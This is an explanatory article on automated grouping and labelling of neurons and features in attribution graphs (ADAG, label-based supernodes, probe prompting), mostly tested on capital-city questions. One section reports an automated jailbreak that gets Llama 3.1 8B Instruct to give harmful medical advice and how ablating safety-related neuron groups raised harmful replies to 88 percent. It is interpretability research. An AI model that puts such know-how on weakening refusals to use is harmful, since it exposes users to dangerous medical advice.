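The attribution method needs a correction for Llama's neurons, because each neuron multiplies two quantities that it computes from the residual stream. If the quantities are 2 and 3, their product is 6. The gradient with respect to the first is 3, so its contribution is 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient with respect to the second is 2, so its contribution is also 6. The total is 12, twice the true value, so the method halves each contribution. Without this correction, the attribution would double each time a path passed through an MLP layer.

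Arora and colleagues traced the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and kept the 257 neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5 percent of the combined value of the five highest logits. They then picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". The groups matched those Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the sorting depended on people reading neuron descriptions. Arora and colleagues name grouping and description as the steps that most needed automating, and the same four researchers built ADAG to do both. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, have since used ADAG to produce neuron graphs for a different grouping method.

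### What activating text leaves out

Grouping neurons by the text on which they are active would be simpler, but it can fail, as the hand-made Dallas groups show. One neuron in the "say Austin" group has the automatic description "words ending in 'un'", which does not indicate that it helps the model answer "Austin". A neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. A person who knows the task can guess why each neuron belongs in its group, but a program that compares the descriptions might well separate them from their groups.

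The difficulty extends beyond neurons. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* used steering to test descriptions written from activating text, and found that they fail to capture how features affect the output.

As with the features that CircuitLens explains, a neuron's activity may be caused by other tokens. When the ADAG team traced neurons in later layers back to the prompt, most of the attribution went to the marker at the start of the text. The team suspects that heads attend to this marker by default, and excludes it from later calculations. Neurons can also affect distant tokens, and the neurons that contributed most to an output token tended to be further from it in early layers than in later ones.

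### Attribution profiles

ADAG describes each neuron by its attribution profile, which has two parts for every prompt:

- The input attribution measures how much each token of the prompt drove the neuron.
- The output contribution measures how much the neuron raised or lowered the logit of each possible next token.

Both parts of the profile come from gradients, so the profile is based on a neuron's causes and effects within the model and doesn't depend on the nearby words. The output part also separates neurons that promote an answer from those that suppress it, even if both are active on the same text.

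To compare two neurons, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input attributions and, separately, of their output contributions. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. ADAG changes negative values to zero and combines the two results with a harmonic mean. Over *n* prompts,

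similarity = (1/*n*) Σ 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* is the input similarity and *b* the output similarity on one prompt, after the change to zero. If both are zero, that prompt adds nothing.

Here is an invented example for three neurons on the Dallas question:

| Neuron | Input from "capital" | Input from "Dallas" | Effect on "Austin" | Effect on "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | +2 | −1 |
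| B | 2 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | +3 | −1 |

The input similarity of A and B is

(3 × 2 + 1 × 1) / (√10 × √5) = 0.99

On inputs alone, the two neurons look almost identical. But A raises "Austin" and lowers "Texas", while B does the reverse. Their output similarity is

(2 × −1 + −1 × 1) / (√5 × √2) = −0.95

ADAG changes this to zero, so the harmonic mean is zero and A and B have no similarity on this prompt. A and C also have an input similarity of 0.99, but their output similarity is 0.99 too, so their harmonic mean is 0.99.

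The ordinary average of A and B's two similarities, 0.99 and −0.95, is 0.02. One alternative the team tried rescales such averages from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, which would give A and B a similarity of 0.51. The harmonic mean is also stricter about partial matches. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.99 and an output similarity of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.55, but the harmonic mean is 0.18.

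The protection is weaker over a whole set of prompts, because ADAG averages the results. If A and B oppose each other on one prompt but have a harmonic mean of 0.8 on another, their overall similarity is 0.4, and they could still end up in the same group.

The capitals dataset has 50 questions that differ only in the city they name, so the profiles show what a neuron does on questions of this form. The same neuron might have another function in ordinary text.

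### From similarities to groups

The similarities form a network of strong and weak links between neurons. Spectral clustering looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It gives each neuron new coordinates that place strongly linked neurons close together, then groups the neurons by those coordinates. Two neurons that are only moderately similar can end up in the same group if they are both strongly linked to the same others. The researchers chose the number of groups, using 64 for the capitals questions.

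They compared this method with two more common ones. K-means places a chosen number of centres among the neurons, then repeatedly assigns each neuron to the nearest centre and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. Ward clustering starts with each neuron in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least spread. They also tried variants of their own method, including one that used the ordinary average instead of the harmonic mean.

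The team chose the harmonic-mean version of spectral clustering because it was the least likely to put promoting and suppressing neurons in the same group, and its groups were cohesive and balanced in size. The rate of mixing is low partly because the formula gives neurons with opposite effects a similarity of zero. Separating them is useful because a mixed group would be hard to describe or steer, but it doesn't prove that each group corresponds to one step in the model's computation.

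### Describing and scoring each group

ADAG describes a group's inputs and outputs separately, then combines the two descriptions into one label:

1. An explainer sees prompts in which ADAG has highlighted the tokens that drove the group, and describes what they have in common. A judge predicts the input attributions from the description, and the score measures how well the predictions match the real values.
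2. Another explainer sees prompts followed by possible next tokens. Each token has a number from −10 to 10 for how strongly the group suppressed or promoted it. A judge reads the resulting description and predicts the numbers.
3. A language model reads both descriptions for every group and gives each group a distinctive label of one to three words. If the group suppresses something, the label takes the form "not[southern capitals]".

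For Llama, the explainer and judge in the first step are models that Transluce had fine-tuned to describe neurons. They did best when ADAG used the strictest threshold that still left at least one piece of text highlighted. Choosing the highest-scoring description from 20 candidates instead of five also helped substantially.

The team compared these descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups it had assembled by hand for the Dallas question, two more than Arora and colleagues list. The expert saw the same evidence as the explainer, and the same judge scored both sets of descriptions. For inputs, the language model's mean score was 0.774 and the expert's was 0.779. For outputs, the language model scored 0.812 and the expert 0.648.

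The language model's scores are for the best of 20 attempts at each description, which gives it an advantage. If scores varied between attempts with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 20 would average about 0.09 higher than a typical attempt. The standard deviation would have to be about 0.09 to explain the whole difference on outputs. The language model may therefore be better at describing outputs, but the size of its lead is uncertain. On inputs, it needed 20 attempts to match the expert.

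The test also covers only eight groups and one expert. Arora and colleagues chose the neurons partly because their descriptions were meaningful, so these groups are probably easier to describe than the ones ADAG forms by itself.

Some of ADAG's own groups have poor input descriptions. The Florida group's input description refers to names that include "Tucson", "Cedar" or "Birmingham", none of which has an obvious connection to Florida. Its output description is much better, listing "Jacksonville", "Florida" and the first part of "Tallahassee" as tokens the group promotes. The final label, "Florida geography", is clearly based more on the outputs.

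The scores apply to the two longer descriptions, not to the short labels. The team published the labels in two lists, one with the steering results and one with the full descriptions, and the same group often has a different label in each. Group 36 is "Los Angeles California" in one list and "state tokens" in the other. Group 0 is "western state capitals" in one and "Montana capitals" in the other.

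### Removing groups from the Dallas circuit

The team tested the groups by ablating them one at a time. Without any change, Llama answered the Dallas question with "Austin" 96.5 percent of the time, measured as the probability of the next token. Four groups had the clearest effects:

| Group removed | Probability of "Austin" | Next or new leading answer |
|---|---|---|
| capital city first token | 0.2% or less | Texas, 93.4% |
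| Dallas Texas | 52.7% | Oklahoma, 22.1% |
| capital city initiation | 87.9% | Texas, 9.3% |
| not[southern capitals] | 98.4% | Texas, 1.2% |

The first result fits its label well, since removing the group that promotes the beginnings of capitals' names makes the model name the state instead. The same ablation had a similar effect on two other questions, where the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento" and became much more likely to answer "Georgia" than "Atlanta". Arora and colleagues had already found that steering a single neuron in their "say a capital" group could change the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions.

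Removing the "Dallas Texas" group also had a specific effect, shifting probability toward the capitals of other states. "Atlanta" rose to 11.8 percent, and "Oklahoma", which may be the start of "Oklahoma City", also became more likely. This suggests the group supplies the location, while other neurons supply the instruction to name a capital. As with the Dallas graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, these changed answers are stronger evidence than the edges.

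When the team removed each of the other 21 groups on this question, the probability of "Austin" was between 94.1 and 96.9 percent. Many of these groups are labeled as being about places such as Iowa or Hawaii, so removing them should have little effect if the labels are accurate.

The evidence for the labels of suppressing groups is weaker. Eleven of the removed groups have labels of the form "not[…]", and most of these refer to capitals or to factual answers in general. If such a group suppresses "Austin", removing it should make "Austin" more likely. The probability of "Austin" rose for five groups, stayed the same for three and fell for three, including "not[direct capital answers]". All the changes except the one for "not[southern capitals]" were about one percentage point or less, so they provide little evidence either way.

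Even the label "not[southern capitals]" is incomplete, because it omits the state names that the group also suppresses. For the question about Georgia, removing any one of several other groups had almost no effect and left the model's probability at about 63 percent for "Georgia" and 34 percent for "Atlanta". When the team removed "not[southern capitals]", "Georgia" rose to 72.3 percent and "Atlanta" fell to 26.6 percent, the opposite of what the label suggests. The group's longer output description explains this result, since it lists both state names and capitals among the suppressed tokens, and removing the group evidently helped the state's name more.

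The team repeated the experiment with a larger open model, Qwen3 32B, and found a cleaner circuit. On the Dallas question, removing a group labelled "Austin Dallas capital" cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100 percent to 2.6 percent. Removing another group, labelled "Sacramento S-capitals", cut it to 1.0 percent. The researchers describe this second group as a broad group for capitals. Here, the grouping found neurons that matter for the answer, but a person looking for the source of "Austin" would have had little reason to choose the second group from its label.

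### Harmful medical advice

ADAG's most practical test involved a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. In 2025, four Transluce researchers, two of whom later worked on ADAG, used an automated search to find one that leads Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give harmful medical advice. They also tested 150 variants with similar meanings, whose success rates ranged from 0 to 88.5 percent.

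The ADAG team traced all the variants and divided the neurons into 20 groups. It then steered each group on the original prompt, either removing it or doubling its activity, and generated 50 replies each time. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the replies were harmful and whether they were coherent. Without steering, 28 percent were harmful. The team highlights five groups:

| Label | Harmful replies, group removed | Harmful replies, group doubled | Does the effect fit the label? |
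|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% | Yes |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% | The label predicts no direction |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% | The label predicts no clear direction |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% | No, it appears to be reversed |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% | No, removal had the opposite effect |

The grouping found neurons that affect the model's behavior. Ablating one group of 13 neurons, labeled "pills safety redirect", raised the rate of harmful replies from 28 to 88 percent. This increase fits the label, since removing neurons that redirect the model towards safety should make harmful replies more common. The ablation also did some general damage, raising the share of incoherent replies from 5 to 21 percent.

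Removing the "medication safety deflection" group eliminated harmful replies. None of the replies was incoherent, so the model had not broken down. The label most naturally means that the group steers the model away from unsafe advice, in which case removing it should have increased harmful replies. The label could also mean "deflection *from* safety", which would fit the result, but a label that supports both readings doesn't help anyone predict the effect of removing the group.

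If the "Unsafe pill advice framing" group encourages unsafe advice, removing it should lower the rate of harmful replies, but the rate doubled. Doubling the group's activity also raised the rate, from 28 percent without steering to 38 percent, though with 50 replies per condition this difference could easily be chance.

Another reason small increases are weak evidence is that doubling a group's activity raised the rate of harmful replies for 17 of the 20 groups, whatever their labels. Disturbing the model may make its refusals less reliable in general. Labels outside the five highlighted groups have similar problems. For example, doubling the activity of "safety refusal trigger" raised the rate to 66 percent, so strengthening that group to make the model safer would have made it less safe.

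The team also correlated each group's attribution with the success of the 150 prompts. For "pills safety redirect", the correlation was −0.70, so prompts on which the group had more influence tended to produce fewer harmful replies, which agrees with the steering result. For "medication safety deflection", the correlation was −0.57, which also suggests a protective role, yet removing the group stopped the harmful replies. The prompts differ in many ways besides the activity of one group, so a correlation across them can have another cause. Steering is better evidence of what the group does on the original prompt, although it doesn't show that the group has the same effect on the variants.

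One likely reason for the reversed labels is that the descriptions and the steering test measure different things. ADAG traced the circuits from the last token before the reply, so a group's output contributions measure only its effect on the reply's first token, while the judge read the whole reply. A group may promote an opening that looks like the start of a refusal and still lead to harmful advice a sentence later. The capitals questions avoid this problem because the first token of the reply usually reveals the answer.

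A group's label can also miss a more general function. Removing the group labelled "urgent medication reminders" stopped harmful replies completely, but the researchers think this group controls instruction-following in general. If so, the harmful replies stopped because the model no longer did what the prompt asked, and the group has no special connection with medication or urgency.

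## Can a language model group features just by reading their labels?

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group neurons by their measured causes and effects, then have language models describe the groups. Patel and colleagues instead label every feature in an attribution graph first, then ask a language model to sort the features into supernodes by their labels. They use no clustering algorithm and give the model no information about how the features affect one another.

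This simple method, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, finds the state or country that links the question to the answer on 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. Its groups are about as coherent as human-made ones. They score much higher on one of two tests, but that test favours groups formed from labels. Nearly all the experiments use transcoder features from Gemma-2-2B, and GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the labels and forms the groups.

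### Three passes over a list of labels

To label a feature, GPT-5 mini reads five passages that activate it, the tokens it most promotes and suppresses, and the prompt under study. It writes a label of up to five words and a short elaboration. One feature in the Dallas graph became "Texas (state)", with a note that it activates on Texas place names and promotes tokens such as "Texan". The grouping then takes three passes:

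1. **Form groups.** GPT-5 mini reads the labels of the 50 features with the most influence on the output. It proposes and names groups, and leaves out features that have little to do with the prompt.
2. **Assign the rest.** It reads the remaining labels in batches of 50 and puts each feature into an existing group or leaves it out. It may add a group only for a relevant concept that the existing groups lack.
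3. **Clean up.** It reviews all the groups with their members, merges equivalent ones, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features.

In every pass, it also sees the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens.

The amount of work depends on how heavily the graph is pruned. For the capitals questions, Patel and colleagues kept only the nodes that account for 40 percent of the influence, which left 40 to 80 per graph. A graph of that size costs about $0.05 to annotate. For the comparison with human groups, they raised the threshold to 70 percent, which left about 585 features. These filled 11 batches in the second pass and cost about $0.60. Both work out to roughly a tenth of a cent per feature, whereas a researcher may need one to two hours to annotate a graph. At this price, Patel and colleagues could also annotate 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences.

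### How coarse should a group be?

The useful level of detail depends on the prompt. On the Dallas question, features for several other Southern states can share one group, but Texas features need their own because they explain the answer "Austin". Patel and colleagues therefore let the number of groups vary, whereas the ADAG team fixed it in advance. They instruct GPT-5 mini to keep a distinction only if it helps a reader understand why the model gave this output. They also tell it to prefer two narrow groups to one vague group in the first pass, because the third pass can merge groups but can't easily recover a lost distinction.

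Other instructions concern the role of a feature. A group that promotes a word must stay separate from a group that represents it, and a group that suppresses the word must stay separate from both. If GPT-5 mini followed the instructions strictly, it would treat four labels from the Dallas graph like this:

| Feature label | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Texas (state) | A group of its own, because Texas links Dallas to Austin |
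| Dallas (city) | A separate group, because the prompt names Dallas |
| say capital city | A "say" group, apart from features for the word "capital" |
| capital (economics) | A group called "capital (general)", for meanings that the prompt doesn't use |

GPT-5 mini should also leave out features for grammar and sentence structure unless the prompt is about them. This exception covers four of the 15 prompts in the comparison with human groups. One of them is "The keys on the cabinet", which Gemma continues with "are".

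These instructions make graphs easier to read, but they could also make them too predictable. GPT-5 mini receives the question and the likely answers, so it can predict which steps a person would expect. It then drops groups with no clear connection to those steps, and could drop a feature's group because the feature affected the answer in an unexpected way. As safeguards, Patel and colleagues require group names to come from the members' labels, not the prompt, and say that groups for competing answers or neighbouring places should usually stay.

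On the 15 comparison graphs, the third pass reduced the average number of groups from 11.1 to 8.3 and the number of grouped features from 250 to 208. The test scores barely changed, and they can't show whether GPT-5 mini was right to drop those features.

### Comparing the groups with human ones

The 15 human-annotated graphs come from a demonstration of *circuit-tracer*, the software library by Hanna and colleagues. The prompts include facts about Michael Jordan in three languages, analogies such as "Mexico:peso :: US:", and two small sums. Annotators using this software see a feature's passages and promoted tokens, as well as the nodes most strongly connected to it.

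Patel and colleagues compared which features each group contained, not what people had called it. For every group, whether human, automatic or random, one language model labelled the members and another turned those labels into a single description. A judge then took two tests:

- In feature detection, it reads the group's description and ten feature labels, and picks the one label that belongs to a member of the group. Guessing earns 10 percent.
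- In text detection, it reads the description and ten passages with the activating tokens highlighted, and picks the five that activate members of the group. Guessing earns 50 percent.

The wrong options come from ungrouped features in the same graph. Patel and colleagues ran each question five times with different random choices, then averaged the scores across the groups in each graph and across graphs.

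| Grouping | Feature detection | Text detection | Groups per graph | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Automatic, top 100 features | 83.1% | 82.1% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 8.3 | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – | – |

The human groups are closest in size to the automatic groups formed from the top 50 or 100 features. The human groups and these automatic groups do equally well on text detection, where the judge finds about four of the five passages. On feature detection, these automatic groups score 14 to 17 percentage points higher.

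### Why feature detection favours the automatic groups

GPT-5 mini groups features because their labels seem related. In feature detection, the judge then looks for the label that best fits a summary of those same labels, which gives GPT-5 mini an advantage over a person who grouped the features on other evidence. For example, Ameisen and colleagues put a "synergy" feature in their Michael Jordan group. If its label were "synergy", a judge would probably not match it to that group, however well the feature fitted the computation.

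The test can also miss errors in the labels. Suppose a feature activates on hotel bookings but is labeled "Texas cities". GPT-5 mini would put it in the Texas group, and in feature detection the judge would see the same label and choose it correctly. Text detection could expose the mistake, because the judge would see passages about hotels. Such errors are a practical concern, since a judge that had to match the evidence for a single feature to the right label out of ten succeeded 79.9 percent of the time.

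Feature detection stayed between 81 and 83 percent when GPT-5 mini read the top 50, 100, 150 or 200 labels, then jumped to 93.4 percent when it read them all. The jump is probably due to how the wrong options were chosen. In the partial runs, a Texas feature whose label GPT-5 mini never read may have counted as ungrouped and appeared as a wrong option for the Texas group. In the full run, GPT-5 mini had already grouped most such features, so the wrong options were mainly features it had rejected. Human annotators also leave most of a graph ungrouped, grouping about 34 features on average, so comparing their groups with the full run is unfair to them.

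Even random groups score 22.1 percent, more than twice the rate for guessing, partly because each group's description is based on the labels of all its members, including the label the judge has to find.

Text detection is the better comparison, although the group descriptions still come from model-written labels. A judge could also pass the test without using the description, because five passages about Texas resemble one another and five unrelated passages do not. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a different shortcut in public data for testing feature labels. For 500 features of GPT-2 Small, a rule that only checked whether the middle token was marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the labels and 0.5 for guessing. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and the rule would not work on Patel and colleagues' passages.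 But repeating Patel and colleagues' test with shuffled descriptions, one of Chen's controls, would show how much their judge depends on the description. Relying on resemblance would matter less for comparing groups than for assessing their descriptions, because the judge would still be measuring whether a group's passages share a theme.

Patel and colleagues repeated the tests with two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. On feature detection, the automatic groups from the full run still led by more than 26 points. On text detection, the human groups were slightly ahead, by 81.9 to 81.3 percent with Gemini and 72.0 to 70.9 percent with Claude. The lead on feature detection therefore doesn't come from GPT-5 mini, as judge, favouring its own work. But changing the judge doesn't remove the advantage of forming and testing groups with the same kind of label.

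The two kinds of group appear about equally coherent on these graphs. There are only about 100 human groups in total, so differences of a point or less mean little. Coherent groups can also be uninformative. Patel and colleagues found that, on addition problems, high-scoring groups were rarely named for a step in the calculation.

Some differences between the groupings don't show up in the scores. For a French prompt asking which season follows spring, GPT-5 mini formed a "say summer" group, while the human annotators formed a broader group for seasons and times of year. The narrower group explains the answer better, but Patel and colleagues chose which graphs to display, so this example can't show how often their method produces a better group.

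### Finding the state or country in between

For a test with a known target, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts of the form "The capital of the state containing Los Angeles is". In 50 of them the intermediate step is a US state, and in the other 50 it is a country. They checked whether any group in the graph was named after that state or country:

| Result | Prompts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini formed the group | 97 |
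| The graph had suitable features, but GPT-5 mini didn't group them | 2 |
| The pruned graph had no suitable features | 1 |

A program compared the group names with the expected answers, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand. For example, it had failed to match "Portuguese" with "Portugal".

GPT-5 mini could have produced many of these names without using the features, because the fact that Dallas is in Texas is enough to predict a Texas group. The instruction to take names from the members' labels should limit this. GPT-5 mini also didn't create a group for the prompt whose graph had no suitable features, which is reassuring but is only a single case.

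The task suits the method particularly well because the intermediate step is always a proper name, which a label can state directly. The instructions also use "say California" as an example of a good group name. A high success rate here therefore gives little reason to expect the same on tasks whose intermediate steps are harder to name. The count also doesn't show whether each group contained all the right features.

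To test whether the groups affect the answer, Patel and colleagues steered them using constrained patching, a method from Ameisen and colleagues that changes the features' contributions over a chosen range of layers and blocks indirect effects within that range. Setting the state or country group to zero made the correct capital less likely, and doubling it made the correct capital more likely. This happened both on prompts Gemma initially answered correctly and on those it got wrong. The groups therefore contain features that matter for the answer, which the names alone could not establish.

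Patel and colleagues' test shows that a group helps produce the correct capital, but not that the group determines which state's capital the model names. Replacing one state with another is a more specific test. Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap of Texas features for California ones in Gemma-2-2B, using groups they had made by hand. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1 to 8.7 percent, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3 percent.

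### What the labels leave out

Patel and colleagues don't give GPT-5 mini a feature's layer, the token it is active on or the other features it affects. They list these omissions as limitations, and add that their method doesn't trace a graph backwards from the output, as people often do.

Without positions, GPT-5 mini can't separate a Texas feature at "Dallas" from one at the last word of the prompt. The feature at "Dallas" may help identify the state, while the one at the end may help produce its capital. Putting both in one Texas group hides the step that carries information from one word to the other. Combining features from different positions isn't always a mistake. In the Spanish version of the Michael Jordan prompt, Hanna and colleagues' own "basketball" group combines nodes at "Jordan" with nodes at the last word, but they could see the positions and connections when they made that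 choice.

Without edges, GPT-5 mini can separate features with opposite effects, such as one that promotes "Austin" and one that suppresses it, only if the difference appears in their labels. ADAG measures these effects on the prompts under study, so it can separate them even when their labels look alike.

A method that depends on labels also works less well when the labels are poor. To test this, Patel and colleagues used ADAG's software to build graphs of Gemma's neurons for the same 100 prompts. To make the comparison fairer, they collected example passages from the same body of text used for the transcoder labels. Because a neuron's activity can be positive or negative, they wrote a separate label for each sign and used the one that matched the neuron's activity on the prompt.

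| Units | Units per graph | Grouped | Share grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 148.1 | 32.1 | 21.6% |
| Transcoder features | 44.6 | 26.8 | 60.2% |

Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. This fits earlier results cited in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, in which labels for features tended to score higher than labels for neurons. But the shares of features and neurons grouped are not directly comparable, because the neuron graphs have over three times as many units and so probably include more that barely matter. GPT-5 mini also groups a smaller share of features when it reads further down the list. On the 15 comparison graphs, it grouped 54 percent of the top 50 but 45 percent of the top 150. Even 45 percent is about twice the share for a similar number of neurons, although the neuron graphs come from different prompts.

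The missing groups can include the one a researcher most wants to find. For a question about the state containing Burlington, GPT-5 mini formed a Vermont group from the transcoder features but not from the neurons. For Wilmington, Delaware, the feature graph had groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey that the neuron graph lacked.

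## Can fixed rules and test prompts group features, and do the groups control the answer?

Patel and colleagues have a language model group the features, so nobody can trace exactly why a feature ended up in a particular group. Probe prompting sorts features by published rules instead. A language model writes a few short prompts related to the question under study, and the rules assign each feature a role based on where it is active on those prompts. Researchers can often use the resulting groups to redirect the studied model's answer. With groups from the Dallas graph, they got Gemma-2-2B to answer "Austin" to questions about 40 of the 49 other US states. But they searched for the best settings separately for each state, and all their tests used short factual questions.

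*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) introduced the method with five prompts and no steering. In June 2026, Birardi and Gonçalo Paulo replaced that version with *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, which covers 82 questions and about 45,000 steering runs. The first version had measured how much two graphs have in common using only the questions about Dallas and Oakland. In the larger sample, that pair was more alike than about 93 percent of pairs of states, so the first measurement overstated how much graphs usually share.

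### Test prompts and four roles

For the question "The capital of the state containing Wilmington is", the procedure has four steps:

1. Keep the features that together account for 95 percent of the influence on the output.
2. Have a language model pick out the concepts in the question and write a few short prompts about them. Here there were five, including "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware".
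3. Run the prompts through Gemma and record each feature's activity on every token.
4. Use fixed rules to give each feature a role and a name, then merge features that share both into a supernode.

The rules depend mainly on the token where a feature peaks and on how concentrated its activity is. The measure of concentration is

sparsity = (peak − mean) / peak

A feature with activities of 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0 on five tokens has a mean of 2 and a sparsity of 0.8. A feature with activities of 10, 8, 8, 7 and 7 has a mean of 8 and a sparsity of 0.2. There are four roles:

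| Role | Main conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Peaks on the same token in at least 80 percent of the prompts | A feature active on "iPhone" and almost nothing else |
| Concept | Peaks reliably on content words, or is in one of the earliest layers | A feature active on "Edward", "Hopper" and "painter" |
| Relationship | Median sparsity below 0.45 | A feature active on nearly every word of the Delaware prompts |
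| Say X | Peaks consistently on function words such as "is" in at least half of the prompts, and is in layer 7 or later | A feature active on "is" just before the name of a company's founder |

The last role needs an extra step. When a late feature peaks on a function word, the rules search up to seven tokens away for the nearest content word, forwards from "is" and backwards from "of". For example, one feature in layer 20 has its highest activity immediately before the word "capital", although across varied prompts it is most active on "is" and "the" and so looks like a detector for those words. The search finds "capital", so the rules label the feature "Say (capital)".

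That name is a claim about the feature's effect on the output, but the rules assign it based on where the feature is active. A feature could be active before "capital" for some other reason. The tokens that the feature promotes would be more direct evidence of that effect.

The group names also come from words in the test prompts, so if Gemma reached its answer through a concept that the language model hadn't included in them, no group could be named after it. The rules shorten a name of several tokens to its first token, and their lists of function words are specific to a language. On a French question about the opposite of "petit", the English rules produced no usable groups until Birardi added French function words.

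### Are four roles the right ones?

Birardi and Paulo set the thresholds by hand. When they moved each of the four main thresholds up or down by 10 percent, between 0.05 and 1.5 percent of features changed role. Small changes to the thresholds therefore make little difference, but this doesn't show that features naturally fall into four kinds.

A second check suggests that the four roles don't closely match the natural groups in the data. When the researchers clustered about 8,000 features by the same measurements but without the rules, three methods indicated between 8 and 13 clusters. They also forced the features into four clusters and compared these with the four roles using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The index was 0.51 overall, but only 0.35 for questions about US states and 0.24 for questions about paintings. The dictionary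 role in particular seems to combine two different populations, because a fallback rule assigns it some features that don't meet the conditions for any role.

The rules don't always name a feature consistently either. Many features appear in the graphs for two different questions. Sometimes a new name is appropriate, as when "Say (Austin)" in the Dallas graph becomes "Say (Sacramento)" in the Oakland graph. In other cases, the two names are unrelated. These mismatches affected 7.3 percent of shared features for US states and 39.7 percent for books, although the researchers suspect that their automatic check handles literary names badly.

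### The automatic and human Dallas graphs

In the Dallas graph, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups. The researchers compared this with a public graph in which a person had put 21 features (22 according to the paper's appendix) into five groups.

Completeness and replacement scores are one way to compare two groupings. The automatic groups averaged 0.89 for completeness and 0.69 for replacement over the 82 questions. But these scores depend heavily on how many features a method groups, because ungrouped features count as errors. In the 2025 version, a Dallas graph with only 39 features scored 0.83 for completeness and 0.57 for replacement, while the full graph scored 0.90 and 0.72 without any grouping.

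Another result from the 2025 version shows that the scores depend little on the quality of the groups. Birardi grouped the same features from a Michael Jordan graph in three ways: by the rules, by similarity of activity, and by layer and influence. All three groupings had a completeness score of 0.81 and a replacement score of 0.49. Yet features peaked on their group's usual token in 42.5 percent of cases with the rules, 18.3 percent with similarity, and 30.1 percent with layer and influence. A grouping of 458 features should therefore score higher than one of 21, even if the person chose the 21 better.

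The two Dallas graphs also use different prompts, as the human graph's begins with "Fact:". Neuronpedia lists the human graph under per-layer transcoders, whereas Birardi and Paulo's method uses a cross-layer transcoder, which tends to give higher replacement scores.

### Swapping one entity for another

Steering is a better comparison because it tests whether the groups affect the answer. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) shows how to steer groups by hand on Neuronpedia. When Lin suppressed the Texas group in the Dallas graph, Gemma answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Lin considers such results strong evidence for an interpretation of a graph, but not proof.

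Birardi and Paulo turned this into a test that runs automatically on thousands of pairs. To redirect the Oakland question to Texas, for example, they do the following:

1. While Gemma processes the Oakland question, multiply the contributions of features in the Oakland graph's groups by −2. This reverses their effect, which is stronger than switching them off.
2. Multiply the contributions of features in the Dallas graph's groups by 20. Attention isn't frozen, so the features can also change where heads attend.
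3. Let Gemma write ten tokens and check for "Austin".

A swap counts as a success, called a hit, if the first token matches part of the answer or if one important word of the answer appears. The researchers adopted this lenient rule after finding that a stricter one rejected many correct answers, and they apply it to every condition.

They ran the test on four kinds of question:

| Subject | Form of the question | Pairs |
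|---|---|---|
| US states | The capital of the state containing Dallas is | 2,450 |
| Books | The author of the book featuring Holden Caulfield is | 90 |
| Products | The company that makes the iPhone was founded by | 132 |
| Paintings | The first name of the painter of Nighthawks is | 90 |

Each question involves a named concept, an intermediate concept and an answer. In the question about Dallas, these are the city, the state and the capital. The researchers can steer the groups for any one, any two or all three concepts, which makes seven combinations.

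Steering only the intermediate concept is the most informative test, because Gemma then has to produce the answer itself. Swaps succeeded 24.1 percent of the time with only the state groups and 63.3 percent with only the book groups, so boosting features for a book was often enough to make Gemma name its author. Steering only the answer groups is a weaker test of an explanation, because a group named "Say (Austin)" should produce "Austin" almost by definition. Yet it succeeded only 19.8 percent of the time for states and 10.0 percent for books.

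Steering the groups for the concept named in the question as well usually lowered the success rate. For books, the rate was 66.7 percent with the book and author groups but 5.6 percent when the researchers also steered the groups for the character. They think features for a character or city represent what Gemma reads more than what it should produce.

### Redirecting 49 states to Austin

For the comparison with the human graph, Birardi and Paulo took questions about the 49 other states and tried to change every answer to "Austin". They suppressed the original state with automatic groups in all conditions and varied only the Dallas features that they amplified:

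| Features amplified | States redirected, out of 49 | Average number of features per run |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 96.5 |
| Human groups | 38 | 4.0 |
| The 100 with the most influence | 6 | 100 |
| The 21 with the most influence | 3 | 21 |
| Human features with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 |

The automatic and human groups worked about equally well, since a difference of two states means little. But the human groups used about one twenty-fourth as many features and needed less amplification, with a median multiplier of 2.0 compared with 4.1 in the runs where the researchers had to search for one. A person had evidently found a small set of features that matter for "Austin", while the rules had collected similar features along with many others. However, the human groups' success depended partly on the rules, because the experiments still used automatic groups for suppression.

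The zero in the last row comes from shuffling the names of the human groups, although the paper's main text calls this control random. Shuffling changes which features the researchers amplify when they steer "the state" or "the capital". The result supports the human labels, but the features in the shuffled runs had less than a third as much influence on average, which may be part of why they failed.
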